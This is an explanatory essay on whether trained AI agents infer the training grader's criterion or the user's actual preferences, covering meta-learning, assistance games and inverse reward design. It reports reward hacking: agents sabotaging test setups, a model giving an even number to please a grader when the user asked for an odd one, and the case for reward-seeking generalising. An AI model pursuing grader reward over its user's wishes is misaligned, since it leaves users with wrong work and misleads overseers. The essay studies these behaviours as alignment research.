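# Inferring the training reward or inferring the human's preferences: meta-learners and assistance games

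## Training reward, grader and human principal

In reinforcement learning, a procedure scores what a system does, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use this method heavily to train large language models to write software and operate other programs. A system trained this way on enough different tasks may learn the general skill of inferring from its situation what counts as success. But the person who asks for help and the scoring procedure have different standards of success. Researchers disagree about which standard a trained system ends up tracking, and some doubt that it needs to track either.

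### One training episode

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list. The assistant reads her files, writes code, runs it, fixes a bug and submits the program. Hidden tests then run on it. The training procedure records a 1 if every test passes and a 0 otherwise. It uses that number to change the model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine how the model responds.

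This is close to standard practice. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an openly published recipe for training coding agents, builds each task from a problem description, a codebase and unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour). Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and are there to catch new damage. The reward is 1 only if all the tests pass. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe the same loop for tasks in spreadsheets and on imitation shopping sites.

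What the user wants, what the tests check and the number used in the training update are easy to confuse. A user might want a clean mailing list. She also wants addresses that differ only in capitalization to count as one, since half her duplicates arose that way, but she didn't think to mention it. The tests are a dozen sample lists, each with a correct answer that a programmer wrote in advance. Perhaps none of them includes such a pair, or perhaps one does and the programmer, taking the request literally, counted the pair as two addresses.

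The reward carries less information than the test results. A program that passes eleven of the twelve tests gets a 0, the same as a program that doesn't run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a reward function as mapping correctness, efficiency, security and readability to a scalar signal, and whatever the designer leaves out of that mapping has no effect on training. An agent might also get a 1 when the tests have checked nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, partly because the agent might otherwise "win" by sabotaging the test setup.

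The *training reward* is that number. The *grader* is whatever computes it. In this episode the grader is a test suite; elsewhere it may be a reward model (a separate network trained to predict human ratings), a language model acting as judge, or a person giving ratings. The *principal* is the human on whose behalf the agent should act, here the user. The term comes from economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) connects AI to economics and cites a 1975 paper titled "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B."

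In real training runs, the human principal is often present only as a piece of text. Many of the tasks that Song and colleagues use began as GitHub issues, and the people who filed them will never see the agent's patch. What those people wanted can affect the reward only through the tests.

### What influences what

The human's preferences influence her messages. The user asks for a list without duplicates because she wants one. Her preferences also influence the grader, but less directly, because the programmer who wrote the tests was trying to guess what such a user would accept. The grader and the submitted program together determine the reward, which changes the agent's weights and therefore its behaviour in later episodes.

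In the set-up of *What Broke & Why*, the agent sees the output of its own commands, error messages, file listings, test logs and the changes it has made. It does not see the reward, because a final check computes it after the agent has submitted. The agent does see cues about the grader, and some are explicit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reproduces a prompt for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems in which a written description states the intended behaviour and hidden tests decide whether a solution is correct. The prompt states that the model earns a reward only by passing the test and keeping to the required format. Models use such information. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded as some of its training runs went on.

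The human's preferences don't affect the training reward directly, but they influence both the human's messages and the grader, so the messages are evidence about both the preferences and the grader. A request for a list without duplicates makes it more likely that the user wants duplicates removed and that the tests check for them. An agent that reads the request carefully could be trying to learn what the user wants or what the tests check.

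Some developers base the grader more directly on users' behaviour. Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with its current model and distils them into reward signals. But behaviour doesn't always show what users want. A user who keeps a buggy suggestion without noticing the bug would presumably count as satisfied.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *intended* reward in state S, R(S; Θ\*), from the *observed* reward, R(S; Θₜ). Θ\* is the reward function the user intends, and Θₜ is the one in use at time t. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user intends to reward diamonds, but the reward function initially in use rewards rocks, so an agent that delivers rocks gets full observed reward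 while doing the opposite of its intended task.

### Inferring something the agent cannot see

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action given everything it has seen so far. Song and colleagues write it as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. In a language model, the weights determine the policy. An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish. In Song and colleagues' set-up, an episode ends when the agent submits or reaches the step limit.

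Theorists usually model an episode as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent's action moves it (perhaps with some randomness) to a new state, and each state has a reward. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state and gets only observations that depend on it. The mailing-list episode is a POMDP because the agent sees neither the contents of the tests nor the user's view on capital letters. A good policy in a POMDP therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about the state. It may also include actions whose only use is to improve those beliefs, such as opening another file or asking the user a question.

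An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possibilities before it sees the evidence, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether the user wants capitals ignored, then finds that the rest of her code converts every address to lower case. Suppose also that four in five users who want capitals ignored have code like that, and one in five of the other users do. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for ignoring capitals and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for not ignoring them. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a posterior of 80% to 20%.

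Bayes' rule also applies, with different inputs, to the hypotheses that the *tests* ignore capitals or that they don't. If the programmer wrote the tests without seeing the user's code, the lower-case conversion might be equally likely under both hypotheses, and the posterior about the tests would stay at even odds. The same evidence can therefore greatly change a belief about the user without changing a belief about the grader. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which belief an agent should keep, or which it should act on.

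*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and learns behaviour from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a human in the morning and learns that the human wants coffee. The robot should then help the human get coffee, not want coffee itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the inference problem is ill-posed, because many reward functions can yield the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks to the coffee machine every morning may like coffee, or may like a colleague who is usually there.

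### Which variable?

When an agent has learned to infer "what is wanted here", is it inferring the human's preferences or the grader's criterion? What in training determines which one it infers?

Shared notation makes the difference easy to miss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write θ for the parameters of the human's reward function, which the human knows and the robot does not. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses θ for the parameters of a task, which are drawn at random from a prior at the start of each training episode. In the paper's reward-based tasks, these parameters set the probability that each of two options gives a reward. Both θs are unknown to the agent and affect its reward, but the first describes a person's preferences and the second describes how the training environment assigns reward. To avoid confusion, we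 can reserve θ for the human's preferences and use *hidden task variable* for anything the agent can't observe that differs between training episodes and affects the reward. The human's preferences may also be a hidden task variable, depending on how the training was designed.

Whether an agent is guessing at the user's wishes or at the tests often makes no practical difference. If one of the twelve tests requires the program to ignore capitals, both agents have reason to write the same program, and both get a 1. If no test includes two addresses that differ only in capitals, a program that ignores capitals and one that doesn't both get a 1, but only the first leaves the user with a clean list. Many training algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, as Barber and Denain explain, so they learn nothing on this point from equal scores. If a test counts such a pair as two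 addresses, the program the user wants gets a 0 and the other gets a 1, so training favors the program she doesn't want.

Graders do make mistakes in both directions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. Their objections ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

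OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers errors in both directions. It audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some tests reject working solutions over details that the request never mentioned, some pass half-finished work, and others contradict the behaviour that the request points towards. These tasks come from a benchmark, not a training set, and the graders inside AI companies may be better. But Song and colleagues train on similar tasks, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to gaming as the most important quality of a training task.

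A model can be aware of both what the user wants and what the grader rewards, and act on what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model late in a training run. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the input described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This is a single transcript chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often models behave this way.

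The other important case is when there is no grader. After the assistant is released, a user may ask it for a program that no hidden test will score. She still has preferences the assistant could infer, but nothing in the situation corresponds to the grader's criterion. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that learned to pursue a grader's approval could go wrong here even if the grader had been perfect throughout training.

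There are three broad positions on what trained agents infer. The first is that they infer whatever reward training supplies. The best evidence for this comes from Mikulik and colleagues, who trained agents across many small tasks and found that they came to act almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The second, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalize as a game, is that designers can build an agent whose objective is the human's actual reward and which must learn that reward from the human. The third is that a trained policy need not pursue any inferred reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and that learned to run to the right.

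## The view that trained agents infer whatever reward training supplies

An agent trained in one maze learns the way through it, but an agent trained in thousands of different mazes can learn to explore an unfamiliar one, remember the dead ends and head for the exit, with no further change to its weights. Researchers call this *memory-based meta-learning*, and the resulting agent a *meta-learner*. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a meta-learner should end up behaving as if it did Bayesian statistics. This argument is the theoretical basis for the view that trained agents infer whatever reward they train on.

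### The training loop

The designer starts with a family of tasks and a prior that makes some tasks more common than others. The tasks differ in a hidden task variable, which we can call *z*. In a two-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, and *z* is the pair of probabilities with which the levers pay out. Training then goes like this:

1. Draw a value of *z* from the prior, without showing it to the agent.
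2. Clear the agent's memory and run the agent for a fixed number of steps. At each step the network takes in its memory, its last action and the result, and puts out a new action and an updated memory.
3. Add up the reward.
4. After a batch of such episodes, change the weights so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. Then draw new values of *z* and start again.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) described this as a slow learning algorithm that produces a fast one. Training adjusts the network's weights over many tasks, and the trained network adapts to each new task using only its memory.

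### Why the best policy acts on a posterior

The network acquires Bayes' rule through training, without anyone programming it in. Suppose a machine has one lever, which gives a reward 80% of the time in half of the training episodes and 20% of the time in the other half. Over 1,000 episodes, the first pull gives a reward about 500 times, 400 in the 80% episodes and 100 in the 20% episodes. In those 500 episodes, the second pull gives a reward about 320 + 20 = 340 times, or 68%.

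Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one payment, the probability that the machine is generous is 0.8, so the probability of a second payment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that learns to predict the second payment from the first only has to match the frequencies in its training data, which already reflect the Bayesian probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

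The same reasoning covers actions. Training tries to maximise the average return over tasks,

J(π) = Σ_z P(z) · E[R | z, π],

where R is the total reward in an episode. Two episodes with different values of *z* can produce exactly the same history *h* up to some point. The agent has only *h* to go on, so it can't act differently in the two. We can therefore regroup the sum by history. The value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

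Q(a | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · Q_z(a | h),

where Q_z(a | h) is the reward to expect from then on if the hidden variable is *z*. The weights P(z | h) are the posterior. A policy that maximises J must pick an action with the highest Q after every history that it can reach, so its choices must match those of an agent that holds this posterior and acts on it. The agent's own past actions don't count as evidence about *z*, since it chose them without seeing *z*. Only the results do.

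This claim is about behaviour, and it has a condition. Duan and colleagues note that the agent must act on its beliefs about the task only if different tasks require different strategies. If running to the right is always best, the optimal policy can do that without inferring anything.

The derivation also does not restrict what *z* is. If the designer could reward the agent according to a person's actual preferences, *z* would include those preferences, as it does in an assistance game, which is a kind of POMDP. But R is always the number that training uses, so the agent has reason to infer only what helps predict that number.

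### Small networks against exact answers

Mikulik and colleagues checked the theory on tasks simple enough for them to compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next.

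For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured how far the network's probabilities diverged from the ideal ones. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several different policies can be equally good. By the end of training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents, and in illustrative runs they remained so for 30 steps after training on only 20. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped in networks that could see only the last few steps, which shows that the network needs enough memory to match the ideal agent.

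Mikulik and colleagues also repeated the training ten times from different random weights. The runs behaved differently early on and then converged on the Bayes-optimal policy. They conclude that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training dynamics, meaning that training does not push an agent away from this policy once the agent has reached it. In a way the runs show more than this, since training moved towards the policy from many starting points, but only on tasks where a network of this size could represent the optimal policy.

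An ideal coin predictor needs to store only how many heads and how many tails it has seen. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the agent's memory into the ideal predictor's counts, and found that the translated counts led to the right output. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the agent stores more than it needs to. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the agent may store them differently.

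In the bandit tasks, the memories of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate into counts as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network tends to keep a distinct trace of every history, whether or not it has learned anything. Being able to read a posterior out of an agent's memory is therefore weaker evidence than the match in outputs, because it doesn't show that training put the posterior there.

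### A bandit with a faulty camera

For a bandit whose payout probabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the posterior for each arm is the distribution Beta(α, β). Both α and β start at 1. Each time the arm pays, α increases by 1, and each time it doesn't, β increases by 1. The probability that the next pull pays is α / (α + β). An arm that has paid on three pulls out of four has α = 4 and β = 2, which gives 67%. An untried arm gets 50%.

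A Bayes-optimal player sometimes pulls the arm with the lower estimated chance of reward. Suppose two pulls remain, one arm is known to give a reward 52% of the time, and the other is untried, with an estimate of 50%. Pulling the known arm twice earns 1.04 rewards on average. Trying the new arm earns 0.5 on the first pull. If that pull gives a reward, the arm's estimate rises to 67% and the player pulls it again. If not, the estimate falls to 33% and the player switches to the known arm. The average total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.52, or about 1.09, so exploring is better. A meta-learner can learn this from training without anyone telling it to explore.

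Now suppose the designer cares about wins, and a camera watching the machine triggers a payment whenever it detects a win. Arm A wins 60% of the time and arm B wins 50% of the time. The camera records A's results correctly, but it records 30% of B's losses as wins. B therefore pays 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 65% of the time.

The learner counts payments. With enough pulls, its estimates approach 60% for A and 65% for B, and it settles on B. After 100 pulls of each arm, the estimates are still in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time, and after 700 pulls of each, about 3% of the time, so in a short episode the learner may well end up on A by luck. But the better the learner is, the more reliably it picks B. Every 100 pulls of B bring, on average, 65 payments and 50 wins, where A would have brought 60 of each. The learner has correctly inferred the payment rule, which isn't what the designer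 cared about.

Giving the agent better information about wins doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a light on the machine reliably shows whether each pull really won. The agent could then count wins as accurately as payments and learn that A wins more often. But the weight updates would still depend on payments, so training would still favour the policy that pulls B.

If the camera favours the same arm throughout training, the agent doesn't need to rediscover the fault in each episode. In one of Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks, one arm's payout probability averaged two thirds across episodes and the other's one third. The agents learned to play that task near-optimally too, with the difference between the arms built into their prior. A permanent camera fault would presumably enter the prior in the same way.

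*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports something like this in language models trained by reinforcement learning in gridworlds, small puzzle environments laid out on a grid. Some gridworlds have an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures safety, and training uses only the observed one. After training, the models scored better on the observed reward than on the hidden one. They had shown no such gap before training, and the paper concludes that training on the imperfect reward produced it. That is probably right, though the untrained models scored near the minimum on everything, which left little room for a gap. We also can't determine from the scores whether a model had worked out the reward rule or had picked up a habit that happened to get a high reward.

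### When the agent never sees its reward

The bandit player observes its rewards, and so does the network in RL². At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory over several episodes in the same environment and loses it when the environment changes. In a maze, for example, a good agent uses its first episode to find the target and later episodes to go straight there. Ortega and colleagues point out that if an agent can't work out the reward from its own actions and observations, the designer has to provide the reward as an explicit input.

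Most language model training does not give the model its reward as an input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out the usual mathematics, in which the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the reward appears only in the training objective and the weight update.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), for example, a language model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 office-style tasks. After each attempt, a second language model checks the final response against a list of criteria that experts wrote for that task. The reward is the share of criteria met. It is stored in a data buffer that the training program reads but the model being trained does not see. Often there would be little to show the model anyway. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that many agent tasks give only a success-or-failure signal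 at the end.

The derivation still applies, because *h* can be any history, including one without rewards, but the agent has different evidence. If the payments in the faulty-camera bandit are hidden, pulling an arm no longer teaches the agent anything about which arm pays. But if a red sticker marks the arm with the generous camera in every training episode, the best policy is to pull the arm with the sticker from the first step. The agent learns the connection between stickers and payments through changes to its weights over many episodes, so within an episode it only has to look for the sticker.

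Language models are mostly in this second situation, with prompts, tools, files and command output in place of the sticker. They can exploit a connection between these cues and rewards only if it held fairly steadily in training. This can happen without the AI company intending it. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when an agent of limited capacity learns from a single long stream of data, and they warn that designers then can't easily control what the agent learns to infer.

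Language models can also learn from rewards shown in their prompts, which researchers call *in-context reinforcement learning*. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested this with GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. Before each new attempt, its prompt listed its earlier attempts, with a score after each step. GPT-4.1 also generated the scores, using a separate prompt to rate how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

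By the end, the model had solved 90% of the problems. Drawing independent attempts and keeping the best solved 49%, even though that method used the true answers to choose. Performance fell when the researchers set all the scores to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

To test whether the model was just searching through what it already knew, Song, Moeini and colleagues asked models to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. The models' scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while rival methods levelled off early. The models had no way to know those abstracts beforehand, so they must have learned about them from the scores.

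The results are less uniform than the paper's summary, which says the method beats its rivals in all settings. In the paper's own table, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode solves 80% of a set of competition mathematics problems with this method and 83% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own answers in words. The paper also acknowledges that in earlier work on bandits, language models often needed artificial help and still did worse than standard algorithms.

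More importantly, the prompts labelled each number "Reward", and the main versions of the method either told the model when to build on its highest-scoring attempts or let it choose between doing that and trying something new. The experiments show that language models can use a reward signal to improve within a context, but not that a model will look for one when nobody mentions it. The method also has no protection against a bad score. If GPT-4.1's ratings had favoured some kind of wrong answer, as the camera favours arm B, the model would presumably have come to give more answers of that kind.

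### The argument from varied environments

So far the theory doesn't rule out an agent that scores well by using a separate habit for each kind of task. The best reason to expect something more general is that AI companies train on many kinds of tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, explains this reasoning.

Suppose a model trains on coding tasks, spreadsheets, customer service and much else. A habit such as "make the tests pass" helps only where there are tests. In a new kind of environment, the model has no suitable habit, but it may be able to tell what would score well. If it acts on that, the update strengthens whatever led it to do so. The tendency to "do what is rewarded here" can therefore gain strength in every environment, unlike a habit that applies to only one kind. The essay compares this to language models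 learning general patterns of text rather than memorising particular passages.

"Do what the user wants" is also a general rule, and it would score just as well if graders never made mistakes. But where a test is wrong, as it might be for the mailing list, a model that follows the user loses reward that a model following the grader would get. Over enough environments with faulty graders, only the rule of following the grader always scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is a simple goal. A model with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out that scoring well now will serve that goal later, and a reward-seeker can skip this step.

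*Physics of RL*, a blog post, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. Let *s* be its expected reward when it does, and *l* its expected reward when it relies on local skills instead. Its expected reward in that environment is then

p · s + (1 − p) · l.

Training raises *p* where *s* is greater than *l*, but it also improves both *s* and *l*, so the local skill may catch up before *p* has grown much. This can easily happen with a single environment and a tiny initial *p*. But if reasoning about reward carries over between environments and local skills mostly don't, each added environment helps *p* grow. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking won once the number of environments passed a threshold, which was higher when the initial *p* was smaller.

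The model makes the argument precise but does little to show that it is true. The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as the direct skills. Nobody has measured either in a real training run, and the author describes several of the model's simplifications as unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training might mostly strengthen general competence.

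*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more diverse training can help simpler, game-playing agents distinguish the reward from things that merely accompany it. Among language models, o3 and later models reasoned more about grading as some of OpenAI's training runs went on, which fits the argument.

The main reply is that the graders may be much less varied than the tasks. The behavioral selection essay concedes that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward function, in which case one motivation for each kind would be enough to get the maximum reward. Corecraft has 1,000 training tasks, but a single type of grader scores all of them. A model might do very well on these tasks with the habit of covering everything an expert would expect in the answer. If training at AI companies is similar but on a larger scale, the argument from variety is much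 weaker than the number of tasks suggests.

### How far the theory reaches

The optimality result assumes that training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". This assumption can fail even in bandits. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the agents that Duan and colleagues trained averaged a total reward of 6.7, level with the best standard algorithms. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, they averaged 439, against 464 for a close approximation to the Bayes-optimal strategy and 250 for random play. The same network matched the stronger strategy when the researchers trained it to imitate that strategy directly, so the shortfall came from reinforcement learning failing to find the strategy, not from the network being too small.

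The shortfall in language models is probably much larger. As the behavioral selection essay points out, many models likely finish training without ever exploiting grader faults that would have earned them more reward, because they never happened to try. Their behaviour stays close to what they learned earlier from human text. Such an agent may follow the user's wishes when the Bayes-optimal policy would follow the grader, and the theory gives no estimate of how often.

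The result also covers only the histories that occur in training. Ortega and colleagues write that on other histories, an agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises, which optimality in training doesn't determine. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on what motivated it.

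In the earlier bandit with visible payments, the red sticker could have marked the better-paying arm in every training episode. One agent might then pull that arm because it expects the arm to pay, and another because of the sticker. Both policies earn the optimal reward. If someone then repairs the camera but leaves the sticker in place, the first agent could notice the drop in payments and move to A, while the second stays on B.

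## The view that an agent can be built to infer its principal's reward

The bandit player with the faulty camera learned to pull the wrong lever because its training rewarded payments, while its designer cared about wins. A designer might avoid this by defining the agent's reward as the human's reward and leaving the agent to find out what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Later papers mostly use the broader term *assistance game*.

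### The game

CIRL has two players, a human and a robot, though "robot" can mean any artificial agent. The definition has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both players act in state s
- Θ, the set of preferences that a human might have, one of which, θ, describes this particular human
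- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over starting states and preferences, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward.

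Saying that the robot "receives" rewards is a little misleading, because it can't observe them while it plays. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's policy as a function of past states and actions only, and the human's policy as a function of those and θ. Rewards count towards the robot's total, so they still determine which policy is best. But unlike the bandit player, who could count payments, the robot can learn about θ only from what the human does.

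Games in which each player has private information are generally very hard to solve. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The human takes the action assigned to her own θ. The coordinator then rules out every θ to which the rule assigns a different action.

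This turns the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the coordinator. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| · |Θ| states. The coordinator needs to remember only the current state and the probability of each value of θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The POMDP may still be very hard to solve, because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. The coordinator also programs both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede nobody can do to a real human, though they suggest that the solutions might help people become better teachers.

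### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is small enough to solve by hand. A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior makes every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the robot, working alone, makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

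Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot needs only its average estimate of θ, *m*. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − *m*), ninety paperclips are worth 90*m*, and fifty of each are worth 50 in total, so fifty of each is the best choice only when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

An *expert demonstration* is what the human would do if she ignored the robot and maximized her immediate reward. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot can infer only that θ is below 1/2, so its estimate is m = 1/4. It then makes 90 staples, with an expected value of 67.5.

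This works badly for a human who barely prefers staples. If θ = 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, although that is worth 0.02 less than two staples. The robot, still expecting an expert, concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more to her than the 90 staples.

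Adding up both turns gives the total reward for each choice:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The human should switch from staples to one of each at θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), where 92(1 − θ) = 51, and from one of each to paperclips at θ = 51/92 (about 0.554), where 92θ = 51. If the robot knows that she plays this way, it infers from one of each that θ lies between those thresholds. Its estimate of θ is still 1/2, so it still makes 50 of each. Neither player can gain by changing policy, and this pair of policies is optimal.

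Averaged over all humans, the improvement is only from 69 to about 69.3, because just one human in nine falls between the thresholds. But the example proves that expert demonstrations aren't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them. The human in the example needs to teach only because the reward is hidden from the robot. If the robot could see the reward for her two staples, 2(1 − θ), it could solve for θ exactly.

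Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a larger effect in simulations on a grid with several areas of high reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited the other good areas too, and the robot's estimate of the reward was better on every measure. Both demonstrators were programs, though, and the second had an exact model of how the robot learned.

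### Holding the human's policy fixed

A designer controls only the robot, so it is natural to take the human's behaviour as given. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) does this. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024), the method embeds the human in the environment's dynamics, leaving a POMDP with the assistant as its only agent. This is now usually called an *assistance POMDP*.

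The human's fixed policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), gives the probability of each of her actions for each θ. It is the human model, and the assistant uses it to update its belief *b*:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The same action can therefore support different conclusions about θ, depending on the model of the human. Suppose the human in the staples example makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Making two staples now implies that θ is below 1/3, so the robot's estimate is 1/6, down from 1/4 under the expert policy.

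Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the human as part of the environment. A human whose policy is fixed in this way has no incentive to teach, so any teaching has to be built into the human model from the start.

The advantage is that θ becomes an ordinary hidden task variable, like *z* in the theory of meta-learning. Both theories then describe the same kind of optimal agent but differ in what determines its reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant in a POMDP of this kind.

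### A stated reward as evidence

In practice designers often do write down a reward function, and it is often wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that she truly values in the environment she has in mind:

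P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)]).

Here w̃ is the stated reward function, w\* is the true one and M̃ is the training environment. A robot that follows w̃ in M̃ takes some path ξ, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that path, such as steps or patches of grass. The expectation is the true value of the resulting behaviour. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward function. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a large β she nearly always picks the best. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w\*.

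Suppose a robot can reach its target by a dirt path of six steps, or by a shortcut of four steps that crosses three cells of grass. The designer can write "−1 per step and −1 per grass cell", which sends the robot along the dirt, or just "−1 per step", which sends it over the grass. She writes the longer version. If crossing a grass cell is as bad to her as an extra step, the dirt path is worth −6 and the shortcut −7, so with β = 1 she would choose the longer version 73% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are −6 and −4, and she would choose it 12% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot should now be 86% sure that she minds grass.

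Suppose the robot encounters lava, which neither version mentions. The training map had no lava, so both versions led to lava-free paths, and the designer's view of lava did not affect the value of either. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. A robot that took the stated reward literally would instead treat lava as harmless.

Uncertainty about lava doesn't protect the robot by itself. If the prior makes lava equally likely to be very good or very bad, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward would drive across. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore made their robot cautious. It sampled reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. In small gridworlds it mostly avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on the output of a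 terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. As they acknowledge, the cautious robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason it avoids lava.

The mailing-list tests from the beginning can also serve as a stated reward. If none of the dozen sample lists contains two addresses that differ only in capitals, an agent reasoning this way would conclude that the tests don't show how to handle such a pair, and could ask the user. But the method can't find faults present in training, because it assumes that the stated reward works well there. In the bandit with the faulty camera, the stated reward led to arm B throughout training, so under the formula it would count as evidence that the designer likes B's results. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues also say that their model leaves out systematic bias in the designer's mistakes.

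### Russell's case for uncertainty

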